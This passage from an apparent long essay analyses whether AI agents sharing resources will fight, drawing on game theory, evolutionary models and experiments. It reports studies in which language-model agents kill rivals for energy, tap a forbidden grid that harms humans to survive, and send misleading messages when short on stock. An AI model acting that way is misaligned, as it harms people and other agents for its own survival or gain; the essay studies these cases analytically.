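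Some agents may be unable to give up their ends. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that we have reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing ourselves. Someone who cannot revise an aim isn't governing himself in that respect, so he has no such reason to take the means, though he is still incoherent if he doesn't. John Brunero objects that someone might not know that his aim is fixed, think it over carefully, and decide on the means. This person does seem to be governing himself, so Bratman's answer is incomplete. An agent whose developer has fixed its aim is a natural case for that answer. Such an agent may be unable to take the wide-scope exit of giving up its end, but the developer can still take it by giving the next agent a different aim.

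### Agents that don't do what reason requires

Even if reason requires an attack and the agent knows it, the agent may still not attack. Philosophers call it weakness of will, or akrasia, when someone believes they ought to do something but fails to intend it. Habit can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a man who wants health more than anything else but goes for a cigarette anyway. Likewise, a government might be convinced that an arms race is foolish but renew the weapons budget every year, or be convinced that it should strike first but never give the order.

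Other agents fall short because they can't do the calculation. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people have "bounded rationality". *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) summarises his view that people have limited time, knowledge and computing ability, so they "satisfice". They set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it.

An agent on the server that is 75 percent confident that its rival will show restraint should value restraint at 3, attack at 2.75 and the guard at 3.5. Suppose its aspiration level is 2.5, meaning that it settles for the first option it finds worth at least that much. It will attack if it considers attack first, although both alternatives are better, and hold back if it considers restraint first. With an aspiration level of 3.2, it will keep looking until it finds the guard. To predict its behaviour, we therefore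 need to know its aspiration level and the order in which it considers its options, which are not in the payoff table.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also report three kinds of rational agent that the AI researcher Stuart Russell distinguishes. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every act. An agent with only "calculative rationality" would eventually find the best act, but perhaps too late to use it. A "boundedly optimal" agent does as well as possible with its computing resources. A crude rule such as "never touch another program's processes" may be the best available to a boundedly optimal agent, even if the rule is sometimes wrong, because working out the exceptions would take too long.

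Bernheim argues that several plausible kinds of limited reasoning lead to choices that are almost rationalizable, rather than arbitrary. This is little help in predicting behaviour on the server, where attack and restraint are both rationalizable.

Some agents may not calculate which action is rational. A program trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, often takes random actions during training to find out what works. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that language models can look irrational because people judge them by different standards from those used in training, and that models which learn from human data can pick up human biases. A model that has learned from accounts of human arms races might reproduce one on a server where attacking brings no benefit, while a model trained to leave other programs alone might hold back even when it would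 gain from attacking. As Turner argued about instrumental convergence, much depends on how the agent comes up with plans and chooses among them.

### Could anything count as an agent if it were mostly irrational?

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that what agents do can't differ very much from what is rational. We can't see beliefs and desires directly, so we attribute them to make sense of what someone says and does. According to Davidson, this works only if we find the person largely rational. If a creature's behaviour fitted no sensible pattern of belief and desire, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs or desires at all. Anything that counts as an agent is therefore mostly rational, and we can use this to predict what it will do.

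The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality describes a more recent idea along the same lines. Someone says he intends to go shopping today and knows he must get on his bike now to do it, but he doesn't intend to get on his bike. If he is fully aware of all this and isn't inclined to change his mind, then arguably he doesn't really intend to go shopping. The entry notes a difficulty with this view, since it must deny either that anyone can be knowingly weak-willed or that such weakness is irrational. Davidson himself thought that people do sometimes act against their better judgement.

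He was probably right that something wholly irrational would not count as an agent. We do predict people successfully by assuming that they will take obvious means to their ends. But a largely rational agent can still have many lapses, and a single lapse can be enough to start a fight.

We also can't predict conflict from Davidson's principle alone, because an interpreter can explain either attack or restraint as rational. If an agent on the server attacks, the interpreter can suppose that it feared an attack or wanted the machine to itself. If it holds back, the interpreter can suppose that it trusted its rival. To predict which it will do, we need evidence about its beliefs and desires from its other behaviour.

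### Can others exploit an incoherent agent?

Davidson also contributed to another argument for expecting rationality. In 1955, he, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes discussed people whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers the first time slot on a server to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and will give up a minute of processor time for each swap to a slot it prefers. If it starts with the third slot, it will swap to the second, then to the first, then back to the third. It will then be back where it began, but with three fewer minutes of processor time. Philosophers call this a money pump.

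Writers on AI safety, beginning with Omohundro, generalised the idea, arguing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will lose out in some such way, and that a sufficiently advanced AI system will avoid this. Harris's *Summary* of the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* lists three claims that would let us predict such a system's behaviour: it will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. Bales argues that the case for treating advanced AI as a maximiser fails, but he thinks we can learn something about how to model these systems from the way it fails.

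*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) argues against the second claim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem states that an agent's choices fit expected utility theory if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't mention exploitation. One condition, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

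Thornley argues that an agent could reasonably have a gap in its preferences, where it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. You may, for example, have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make you prefer the egg, but it may well not. An agent with this gap could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't require the second swap, so it can keep the album by adopting a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness without making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and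 it can reason backwards from them.

Those conditions are demanding, and the agent also has to remember what it has turned down, but the example shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended money-pump arguments for all four conditions in a 2022 book, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness. Tarsney, whose proofs about power assume expected utility maximisation, says he is also sceptical that optimisation must produce it. An agent might also have a gap between finishing its own job sooner and sparing its rival's job, in which case it could attack or hold back without being irrational.

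The other two claims in Harris's list are also questionable. An agent has to worry about exploitation only if somebody can exploit it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality notes that the loss in these arguments is usually hypothetical and that only someone with full knowledge of the agent's mind could extract it. Knowing that an agent maximises expected utility does little to help us predict how it will treat a rival unless we also know what it values and believes.

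Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments imply a force pushing agents towards consistently doing whatever makes their favoured outcomes more likely. This claim is weaker than a theorem, but it is plausible, since an agent that keeps losing things it values has a reason to change. But the force would make an agent more consistently peaceful or aggressive depending on which it already was.

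### Does anarchy push agents into rivalry?

Kenneth Waltz's way of predicting competition relies much less on how well agents reason. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explains the behaviour of states by the structure of the international system, chiefly the lack of any authority above states and the distribution of power among them. States that neglect their own safety suffer for it. Some may disappear, and the rest learn to copy the states that do well. A state can therefore arm itself without having worked out that it should.

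In a 1992 reply, *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*, Alexander Wendt accepted that states have no government above them but denied that this alone makes them rivals. Two parties who have never met have no history of threats, and he thought it would be strange to assume that the first visitors from another planet were about to attack. Parties learn whether to fear each other from what each does and how the other responds. In a later article he observed that the United States finds five North Korean nuclear weapons more threatening than five hundred British ones, which a count of weapons wouldn't explain.

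The server example supports Wendt on the main point. No authority protects either agent and the payoffs stay the same, yet mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria, and past dealings may decide which one the agents expect. Once they expect mutual attack, the pressure Waltz describes becomes strong, because an agent that holds back alone gets 0. Wendt accepted something like this, since he thought that a system of mutual suspicion, once it exists, rewards competition and punishes those who try to leave it. If attack is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, expectations make no difference in a single meeting, and Waltz's argument is stronger than Wendt's.

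### Fighting by mistake

Agents can fail to do what is rational, whether that is fighting or holding back. So a proof that restraint is rational doesn't show that they will hold back.

Small rates of error add up quickly. Suppose that two agents have every reason to hold back, and that each independently attacks by mistake in 1 percent of rounds. The chance that neither does so in 100 rounds is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13,$$

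so there is an 87 percent chance of at least one attack. The result may be worse if the agents have adopted the strategy that sustained cooperation in the repeated game, in which each holds back until the other attacks and then attacks for ever. The first accident then starts a permanent fight, and these two agents have even odds of reaching it by round 35.

Misjudgement can do as much harm as accident. If one agent in ten mistakes peaceful rivals for hostile ones and strikes first, about 19 percent of randomly matched pairs will include at least one attacker. This happens even though every agent would prefer mutual restraint and nine in ten have judged their rivals correctly.

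## Does scarcity force agents to compete?

Agents with no reason to fight can still end up fighting by mistake, but scarcity is supposed to give them a reason. If there isn't enough for everyone, anything one agent gets is something another must do without, so it seems they will have to compete no matter how peaceful or well informed they are.

A good is scarce when there is less of it than the agents would together use if it were free. This covers three different situations. There may be too little for everyone to survive, as when two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that will hold only one. There may be enough for everyone to survive but too little for everyone to get what they want, as is usual when people divide up land or processor time. Or the good may be what economists call a positional good, which is valuable only because others lack it, like first place in a race.

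More supply relieves the first two kinds of shortage but not the third, since awarding a second gold medal would make the original mean less. An agent with a relative goal, such as finishing before its rival, faces the third kind no matter how fast the server is.

### Hume on plenty and want

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argued that rules about property are useful only between extreme abundance and extreme scarcity. Where nature provides more than anyone can use, nobody needs such rules. People can't live without air and water, but they usually leave both in common, because nobody loses when someone else takes some. Where water is scarce and land plentiful, people have sometimes owned the water and not the land. When scarcity is extreme, as after a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save them, regardless of who owned it. Property rules exist to bring security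 by keeping order, and they can't do that for a society that is about to perish.

Most societies live between these extremes. People favour themselves and their friends, and they find little in nature that is ready to use, but they can produce plenty by working. Everyone therefore gains from rules that protect what each person makes. On this view, ordinary scarcity is the reason people have peaceful rules of ownership.

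Even Hume's account of extreme want doesn't show that scarcity forces anyone to fight. He writes that a desperate man "may" provide for himself by any means that prudence dictates or humanity permits, which allows him to do so but doesn't require it. When Hume imagines hungry people using force in a famine, they use it to divide the bread equally.

### When a shortage makes fighting worthwhile

Suppose two equally strong agents share a server. Each needs 40 units of processor time to finish its job and has no use for more. They can split the time equally, fight for all of it, or draw lots for all of it. A fight wastes 20 units.

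| Units available | Equal split | Fight | Draw lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Both finish | One finishes | One finishes |
| 80 | Both finish | One finishes | One finishes |
| 60 | Neither finishes | One finishes | One finishes |
| 50 | Neither finishes | Neither finishes | One finishes |

Fighting beats an equal split only if there are at least 60 units and fewer than 80. With 80 or more, an agent that fights gives up a certain finish for an even chance of one. With fewer than 60, the fight uses up so much that even the winner can't finish. A worsening shortage therefore raises the value of winning at first, and later makes the fight unaffordable. (The hawk–dove model in biology also weighs the prize against the damage from fighting.)

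When there are between 60 and 80 units, drawing lots gives each agent the same chance as fighting, without the waste. But extreme scarcity worsens the commitment problem that Powell saw in such lotteries, because an agent that loses the draw and has nothing left to lose has no reason to honor the result.

Scarcity can also make sharing more valuable. Suppose each agent gets either 80 units or none on any day, with equal odds. An agent on its own finishes its job half the time. If two agents pool their supplies and split them, they fail only when both get nothing, so each finishes three quarters of the time. If both reliably got 80 units, neither would gain from pooling.

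The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had solved problems like these. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that users had managed themselves, sometimes for centuries, although standard theory predicted that the users would ruin them. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers had sometimes come to blows over the best fishing spots. They agreed to draw lots for starting places each September and then move one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. Good spots were still as scarce as before, but the fishers had much less to fight about. A fisher who tried to cheat would usually find the rightful user already there and ready to defend the spot.

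Ostrom also described communities that failed. The successful ones tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, users who watched one another, and penalties that started small. They did not need an outside enforcer because they enforced the rules themselves.

Other research on people has found mixed effects. Sebastian Prediger and colleagues reported in 2014 that herders in Namibia were more likely to destroy another person's earnings in an experiment if they came from an area with scarcer grazing. In a 2024 review, Claudia Civai, Christian Elbaek and Valerio Capraro concluded that scarcity can make people either more or less willing to help others.

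### Experiments in which agents can attack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind varied scarcity directly in an experiment with two AI programs. The programs gathered apples on a grid, earning one point per apple. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed its rival for a while. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to hit a rival was to have the apples to oneself. The programs learned by trial and error over 40 million steps.

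The programs fired their beams more when apples grew back slowly. When apples grew back faster than a program could collect them, it didn't learn to attack because it had nothing to gain. But the programs also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer, which made an attack more valuable. They did the same when they gave more weight to future rewards and when they had larger neural networks. Network size mattered because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where hunting together was the harder skill, larger networks made the programs more cooperative.

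Later that year, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied twelve programs in a field where apples grew back only if other apples remained nearby. The programs became so good at harvesting that they stripped the field, and at the low point they collected less than half as much as when they had moved at random. They then learned that when apples were scarce, they could collect more by using a beam to remove a rival from the game. As training went on, they attacked even when apples were more plentiful. The harvest recovered, because the removed programs couldn't pick apples and the field had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the programs harvested much less sustainably.

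In similar experiments cited by Perolat and colleagues, people often divided the resource into territories instead. Language models can produce this solution too. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for a ten-player version of the apple game and revise them using the results. When given only the average score, the models wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves. When also given measures of equality and peace, they wrote code that divided the field into territories and made no attacks. The average scores were almost the same in both cases.

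This makes it harder to treat the 2017 result as a general law about scarce apples. But Gallego didn't vary scarcity, and all ten players ran the same program, which the model had to improve for their average benefit. The rules therefore didn't reward helping one player at another's expense, whereas real rivals might have a reason to seek that advantage.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether eight language models would share or kill in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s program in which simple agents gather food on a grid. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still used one unit per turn, and an agent that ran out died. Each could give energy to the other, or kill it and take its energy.

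| Model | Trials with an attack | Same, when told it was in a game | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The last column is for the original prompt, with no mention of a game. The other three models never attacked either. These figures are consistent with six trials per model in each condition, so 83 percent would mean only five trials out of six.

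Every model faced the same shortage, so the shortage alone can't explain why three attacked and five didn't. The rules made attacking unusually attractive because the instructions listed killing as a way to get energy and attached no penalty to it, but an attack could only postpone death unless food arrived from outside. Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up a survival instinct from human writing. That may be part of the explanation, but one sentence about a simulation game stopped most of GPT-4o's attacks, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to the kind of story they seemed to be in.

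### More scarcity does not always mean more harm

To isolate the effect of scarcity, an experiment has to give the same model different amounts of a resource. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) did this with eleven models. In each run, four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns, and each copy needed 12.5 units of power to do so. The copies could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Their instructions warned that using the grid directly harmed humans.

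Under scarcity, each copy started with 10 units and the battery held another 10, so all four could survive if each drew 2.5. In the other two conditions, each copy started with 15 or 30 units and could survive without taking anything. The table shows the average total number of times the four copies tapped the grid per run.

| Model | Abundance (30 units) | Moderate supply (15) | Scarcity (10) | Survival under scarcity |
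|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that scarcity makes many models behave less ethically. Five of the eleven changed their behaviour significantly with the supply. But behaviour depended far more on the model than on the supply, and the increases didn't match need very well. Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid about 25 times per run when it had more than twice the power it required. Most of its increase came when supply fell from abundant to moderate, although it could survive without the grid at both levels. The further drop to a level that put it in real danger added fewer than two taps.

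The agents also weren't competing in the usual sense. They couldn't attack one another, and a copy that tapped the grid left more in the battery for the rest, though this harmed people outside the group. They almost never gave one another power, perhaps partly because a transfer required both agents to travel to the same table and the instructions warned against spending turns on negotiation. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly didn't tap the grid, yet more than half of its copies died because they failed to divide a battery that held enough for all of them.

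Results from other simulations are also mixed. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents were more aggressive when food was abundant, while moderate scarcity encouraged them to coordinate. Conflict and killing were rare throughout. *The Energy Society* (2026) cut the number of jobs available for earning energy from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but three small ones lasted to the end. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents dividing network resources tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and didn't present one side's gain as the other's loss.

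The clearest sign that scarcity harms dealings between agents comes from a simulated market. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents low on stock had about 1.6 times the odds of sending messages that an AI judge classed as misaligned. With other judges, the estimate fell to about 1.3 or 1.4 and no longer differed clearly from no effect. The agents low on stock may have misled others to get supplies, or they may just have stopped checking their facts.

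### Is an overloaded system a conflict?

Agents can also waste a scarce resource without attacking or deceiving anyone, by all trying to use it at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this with seven agents, each built on a small language model, and a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, the model received recent counts of how many agents had tried to use the resource and produced odds for the next count. Code outside the model combined those odds with the resource's capacity to set the agent's chance of trying. An agent gained a point if it tried when there was room or held back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost one.

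In the simplest design Johnson compared, each agent tossed a coin weighted to match the capacity. The more sophisticated populations mixed different models and let agents adapt, and one version also let them form groups. Coin-tossing caused the least overload when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, but the sophisticated populations did better when it could serve more. With room for five, coin-tossing would overload the system 36 percent of the time, while the sophisticated agents almost never did.

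The coins had an advantage, though, because Johnson had given them the right odds. Low overload also doesn't always mean the resource is used well. Agents that formed groups often sent only three or four users at a time even when there was room for more.

Johnson compares these groups to the tribes in *Lord of the Flies*, and reports that when there was room for only one agent, members of the favoured group won 84 percent of rounds, while the system overloaded in 91.5 percent. Agents scored during an overload by holding back, so the winners must have gained their points in at least three quarters of all rounds by staying away. No agent could take anything from another, and Johnson had added the code that produced the tribes, so the rules explain the tribalism. The experiment does show that the ratio of capacity to population can determine whether adaptation helps.

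Larger models have had the same difficulty. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of three or four commercial models. The larger models overloaded the system 72.5 percent of the time and the smaller ones 53.8 percent, compared with 26 to 31 percent for suitably weighted coin flips. Other differences between the runs may explain some of the gap between larger and smaller models. Mori and Johnson's main explanation is that agents that reason alike from the same history tend to act at the same time.

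An experiment with newer models supports this explanation. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice between two servers. In one test, nine agents still had jobs to finish, and the larger server had room for six jobs and the smaller for two. When the agents learned that the larger server had just come back into service, every agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it. Six jobs went through and the smaller server went unused. This was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because an agent that expected the other eight to choose the larger server had a two-thirds chance of success there and was certain to succeed at the smaller one.

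Whether this counts as conflict depends on the definition. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly enough to include it, because some agents could have done better without making anyone worse off. But none of them acted competitively. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly treats overuse of a shared energy supply as a failure of coordination. This narrower view of conflict is more useful for deciding whether scarcity forces agents to compete, because a group that overloads a server may need only a way to take turns.

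Ezaki and colleagues gave agents numbers without telling them how to use the numbers. When every agent in a group had a different number, those running GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread themselves better across the two servers and finished more jobs, even though capacity stayed the same.

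## Does selection produce competitive agents where reason does not require them?

An agent that copes badly with a shortage may not stay in use for long. People tend to keep and copy the agents that do well and drop the rest, so a behavior can become common even if no agent ever had a good reason for it. This gives the argument about rivals another way to reach its conclusion, because restrained agents might disappear even if they are perfectly rational.

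### Success without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, applied this idea to firms. Economists usually explained firms' behaviour by assuming that they maximise profit, but Alchian objected that a firm facing an uncertain future can't tell which choice will be most profitable. Firms that happen to make a profit still survive, and firms that make losses close, whatever their owners intended.

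He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will too, even if no traveller changes route.

To survive, a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. It may also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by chance. So an aggressive firm or state's long survival doesn't show that aggression helped it.

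In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection: individuals must vary, some variants must survive or multiply more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. The server would meet these conditions if some agents attacked and others didn't, one type finished more work, and operators made new agents by copying the most productive ones. If operators instead wrote every new agent from scratch, attackers could win all their fights without becoming more common.

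Under these conditions, selection can favour either restraint or attack. Suppose agents meet at random on many servers with the original payoffs, and each type multiplies in proportion to what it earns. Restraint then spreads if more than two-thirds of them hold back and dies out if fewer do. A rational agent needed the same two-thirds confidence that its rival would hold back, but selection depends on how many agents actually do, whatever they believe.

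If some agents use the guard worth 3.5, attackers dwindle because guarding always does better than attacking. Once attackers are rare enough, unguarded restraint earns more than guarding and spreads, so in this case defense leads to peace.

### Hawks and doves

In the standard biological model of fighting, animals of two types meet at random over a prize worth $V$. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its payoff by $C$. A dove shares the prize with another dove and gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning.

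| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk gets** | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| **Dove gets** | $0$ | $V/2$ |

If a share $h$ of the population are hawks, the two types do equally well when

$$h\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-h)V = (1-h)\frac{V}{2}, \quad \text{that is, when } h = \frac{V}{C}.$$

With $V = 2$ and $C = 8$, if 10 percent of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 1.5 and a dove 0.9, so hawks multiply. If half are hawks, a hawk averages −0.5 and a dove 0.5, so hawks decline. The population settles at 25 percent hawks, where both types average 0.75. An all-dove population would average 1, but the first hawk to enter it would earn 2.

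As the prize $V$ grows relative to the injury $C$, the share of hawks rises, and once $V$ reaches $C$ every animal is a hawk. With $V = 10$ and $C = 8$, hawks end up with 1 each, whereas they would have had 5 each if all were doves. The animals are in a prisoner's dilemma, though none of them has reasoned about it. When $V$ is below $C$, selection preserves a mixture of hawks and doves, so it does not always eliminate the peaceful type.

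In 1976 the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no mutant can improve on if everyone has adopted it. They concluded that when the contestants are alike, the stable outcome is likely to be a mixture of strategies, in which either different individuals behave differently or each individual varies its behaviour. But they thought that in most real contests the parties differ, for example because one is bigger or better armed.

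Even a trivial difference can prevent fights. Consider the rule "fight if you were here first, otherwise give way". Two animals that follow it never fight, and each averages 1, because each is first half the time. A hawk among them gets 2 when it is first and −3 when it isn't, for an average of −0.5. A dove averages 0.5. The rule is therefore stable, and agents on a server could use it by leaving the processor to whichever job started earlier. (The opposite rule, under which newcomers always take over, is just as stable.)

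Rational agents might behave in all these ways too. In very large populations, stable strategies correspond closely to Nash equilibria. The mixture with 25 percent hawks, for example, matches an equilibrium of the one-off game in which each player fights with a probability of one quarter.

### When harming a rival pays

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, found that stable behaviour in a finite population is "spiteful". An agent acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own, and it does so more as the population gets smaller.

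Suppose an act lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and one rival's by 3. An agent that wants the highest payoff for itself will never do this. But if agents multiply according to how their payoffs compare with those of the others, the agent's reproduction also depends on how much the others lose on average.

| Number of agents | Actor's loss | Average loss among the others | Change in the actor's relative standing |
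|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

With many agents, most of the others lose nothing, and they overtake both the actor and its victim.

The same thing can happen to firms. The economist Milton Friedman suggested that surviving firms will behave as if they maximised profit. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this is not generally true if firms are large enough to affect the market. Suppose that two firms make the same product at no cost, and that the price is 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4, each earns 16, and neither could earn more by changing its own output. If one firm now makes 6 units, the price drops to 2. That firm's profit falls by a quarter, to 12, but its rival's falls by half, to 8, so it now earns more than its rival. Customers pay half as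 much, so spite between rivals isn't always bad for everyone else.

On the server, selection among a few agents can favor an attacker even in an assurance game. An attacker among restrained agents gets 3 from each meeting instead of the 4 it would get by holding back, so a rational agent that trusted its rivals would hold back however many there were. But selection compares the attacker's payoff with those of the other agents. If $n$ agents all meet one another, each restrained agent gets 0 from the attacker and 4 from each of the rest, for an average of $4(n-2)/(n-1)$. This average is 2 with three agents and about 2.67 with four, so the attacker does better than the restrained agents. It does equally well with five agents and worse with six or more.

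*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) gives a method for finding stable strategies of this kind. The method replaces each payoff with the agent's payoff minus its rival's, then looks for an equilibrium of the new game. A finite game has such a strategy unless its relative version is a form of rock-paper-scissors, in which every option loses to some other. The game between two agents on the server with a guard has this form. Attack beats restraint by 3, guarding beats attack by at least half a unit, and restraint beats guarding by half a unit because it avoids the effort of guarding. Selection between two agents would therefore never settle on one strategy, even though the same guard led to peace in a large population.

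The hawk–dove result doesn't hold in small populations either. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), passing the usual test for a stable strategy is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability in a small population. In a population of one hawk and one dove, for example, the hawk gets 2 and the dove 0. Hawks take over completely, although the two hawks then lose 3 each.

Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's idea to small groups of states that must either accept a given division or fight. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, A expected 50 from a fight and B expected 30, so both preferred peace if A's share was between 50 and 70. Suppose A is offered 55, which leaves 45 for B. If A fights instead, it expects to get 5 less, but B expects to get 15 less. If they are the only two states, fighting improves A's relative position,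 because its expected lead over B grows from 10 to 20.

If $n$ states pair off for disputes like this one, and the waste from fighting is fixed, A should refuse any share below $50 + 20/n$ and B any share below $30 + 20/n$. With ten states, both sides accept any division that gives A between 52 and 68. With four, the range is 55 to 65, and with two, the only peaceful division is 60–40. Konrad and Morath find the same pattern in their fuller model, where the states also choose how hard to fight. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests* finds that selection in small populations makes players enter contests more often, and try harder in them, than they would in Nash equilibrium.

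In Konrad and Morath's model, a rule for deciding when to fight may spread because other governments imitate it, rather than because warlike states conquer their neighbours. Governments probably don't copy one another often enough for this to matter much. This kind of selection is more likely to matter for AI systems, since a company can copy or replace one in an afternoon.

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and spite is more likely to succeed among few competitors. The competitors to count are the separate designs competing for the same users, because a million copies of one model succeed or fail together. For spite to succeed, a design must also be able to hurt its rivals without hurting itself much, which an agent on a shared server may be able to do but a chatbot in its own browser window probably can't. The design's spread must also depend on how it ranks against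 its rivals. If a company keeps any system that covers its costs, a rival's loss doesn't help that system survive.

Large numbers are no sure protection. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz in which each agent's success depends on how it does against the particular rival it meets. If $g_{ij}$ is what type $i$ gets against type $j$, and $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, that share changes at the rate

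$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i \sum_j (g_{ij} - g_{ji})\,x_j.$$

Under this rule, only the difference between the two payoffs matters, so spite can spread in a population of any size. An attacker on the server beats a restrained agent by 3 to 0, and it doesn't matter that two restrained agents elsewhere got 4 each.

### What helps cooperation spread

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Experts sent in programs, and each program played all the others. Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat, which was the simplest program in the first tournament and won both. Axelrod then simulated further generations in which programs with higher scores became more common. Programs that exploited naive cooperators did well at first but declined once those cooperators had died out, while tit for tat kept spreading.

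Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match. If the agents on the server play ten rounds of the version in which attacking a restrained rival yields 5, tit for tat gets 18 against an agent that always attacks, and the attacker gets 23. With only these two agents, the attacker wins. If a second copy of tit for tat joins, the two copies get 40 each from their match, so each has 58 in total and the attacker has 46. Tit for tat therefore does well because it scores highly with other cooperators, and it would never win a contest that rewarded only beating one's opponent.

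Tit for tat isn't fully stable, though. In a population that plays it, agents that always cooperate do equally well and can become common by chance, and attackers can then exploit them.

In 2006 the biologist Martin Nowak brought together five ways in which natural selection can favour cooperation. For each, he gave a simple condition under which helping can spread if it lowers the helper's fitness by $c$ and raises the recipient's by $b$.

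| What supports cooperation | Condition | If helping costs 1 and is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Relatedness above $c/b$ | Relatedness above one third |
| Repeated meetings | Chance of another round above $c/b$ | Chance above one third |
| Reputation | Chance of knowing the other's record above $c/b$ | Chance above one third |
| Networks | Number of neighbours below $b/c$ | Fewer than three neighbours |
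| Competition between groups | $b/c$ above 1 plus group size divided by number of groups | Fewer than twice as many members per group as there are groups |

These conditions come from simplified models, and the last two are approximate, but they suggest that some AI agents are well placed to cooperate. Two copies of one model are as closely related as identical twins, and computers can keep perfect records of past dealings. However, competition between groups can make agents hostile to other groups as well as helpful within their own.

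In several of these mechanisms, cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance, a feature that the philosopher Brian Skyrms emphasised in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Suppose that in a single round of the same prisoner's dilemma, each agent meets its own type with probability $r$ and otherwise meets someone at random. When restraint is rare, restrained agents average about $4r$ and attackers about 2, so restraint can spread if $r$ is above one half. Once restraint is common, a rare attacker averages $5 - 3r$, which is less than 4 if $r$ is above one third. Restraint survives although attack is dominant, because a restrained agent tends to get a restrained partner.

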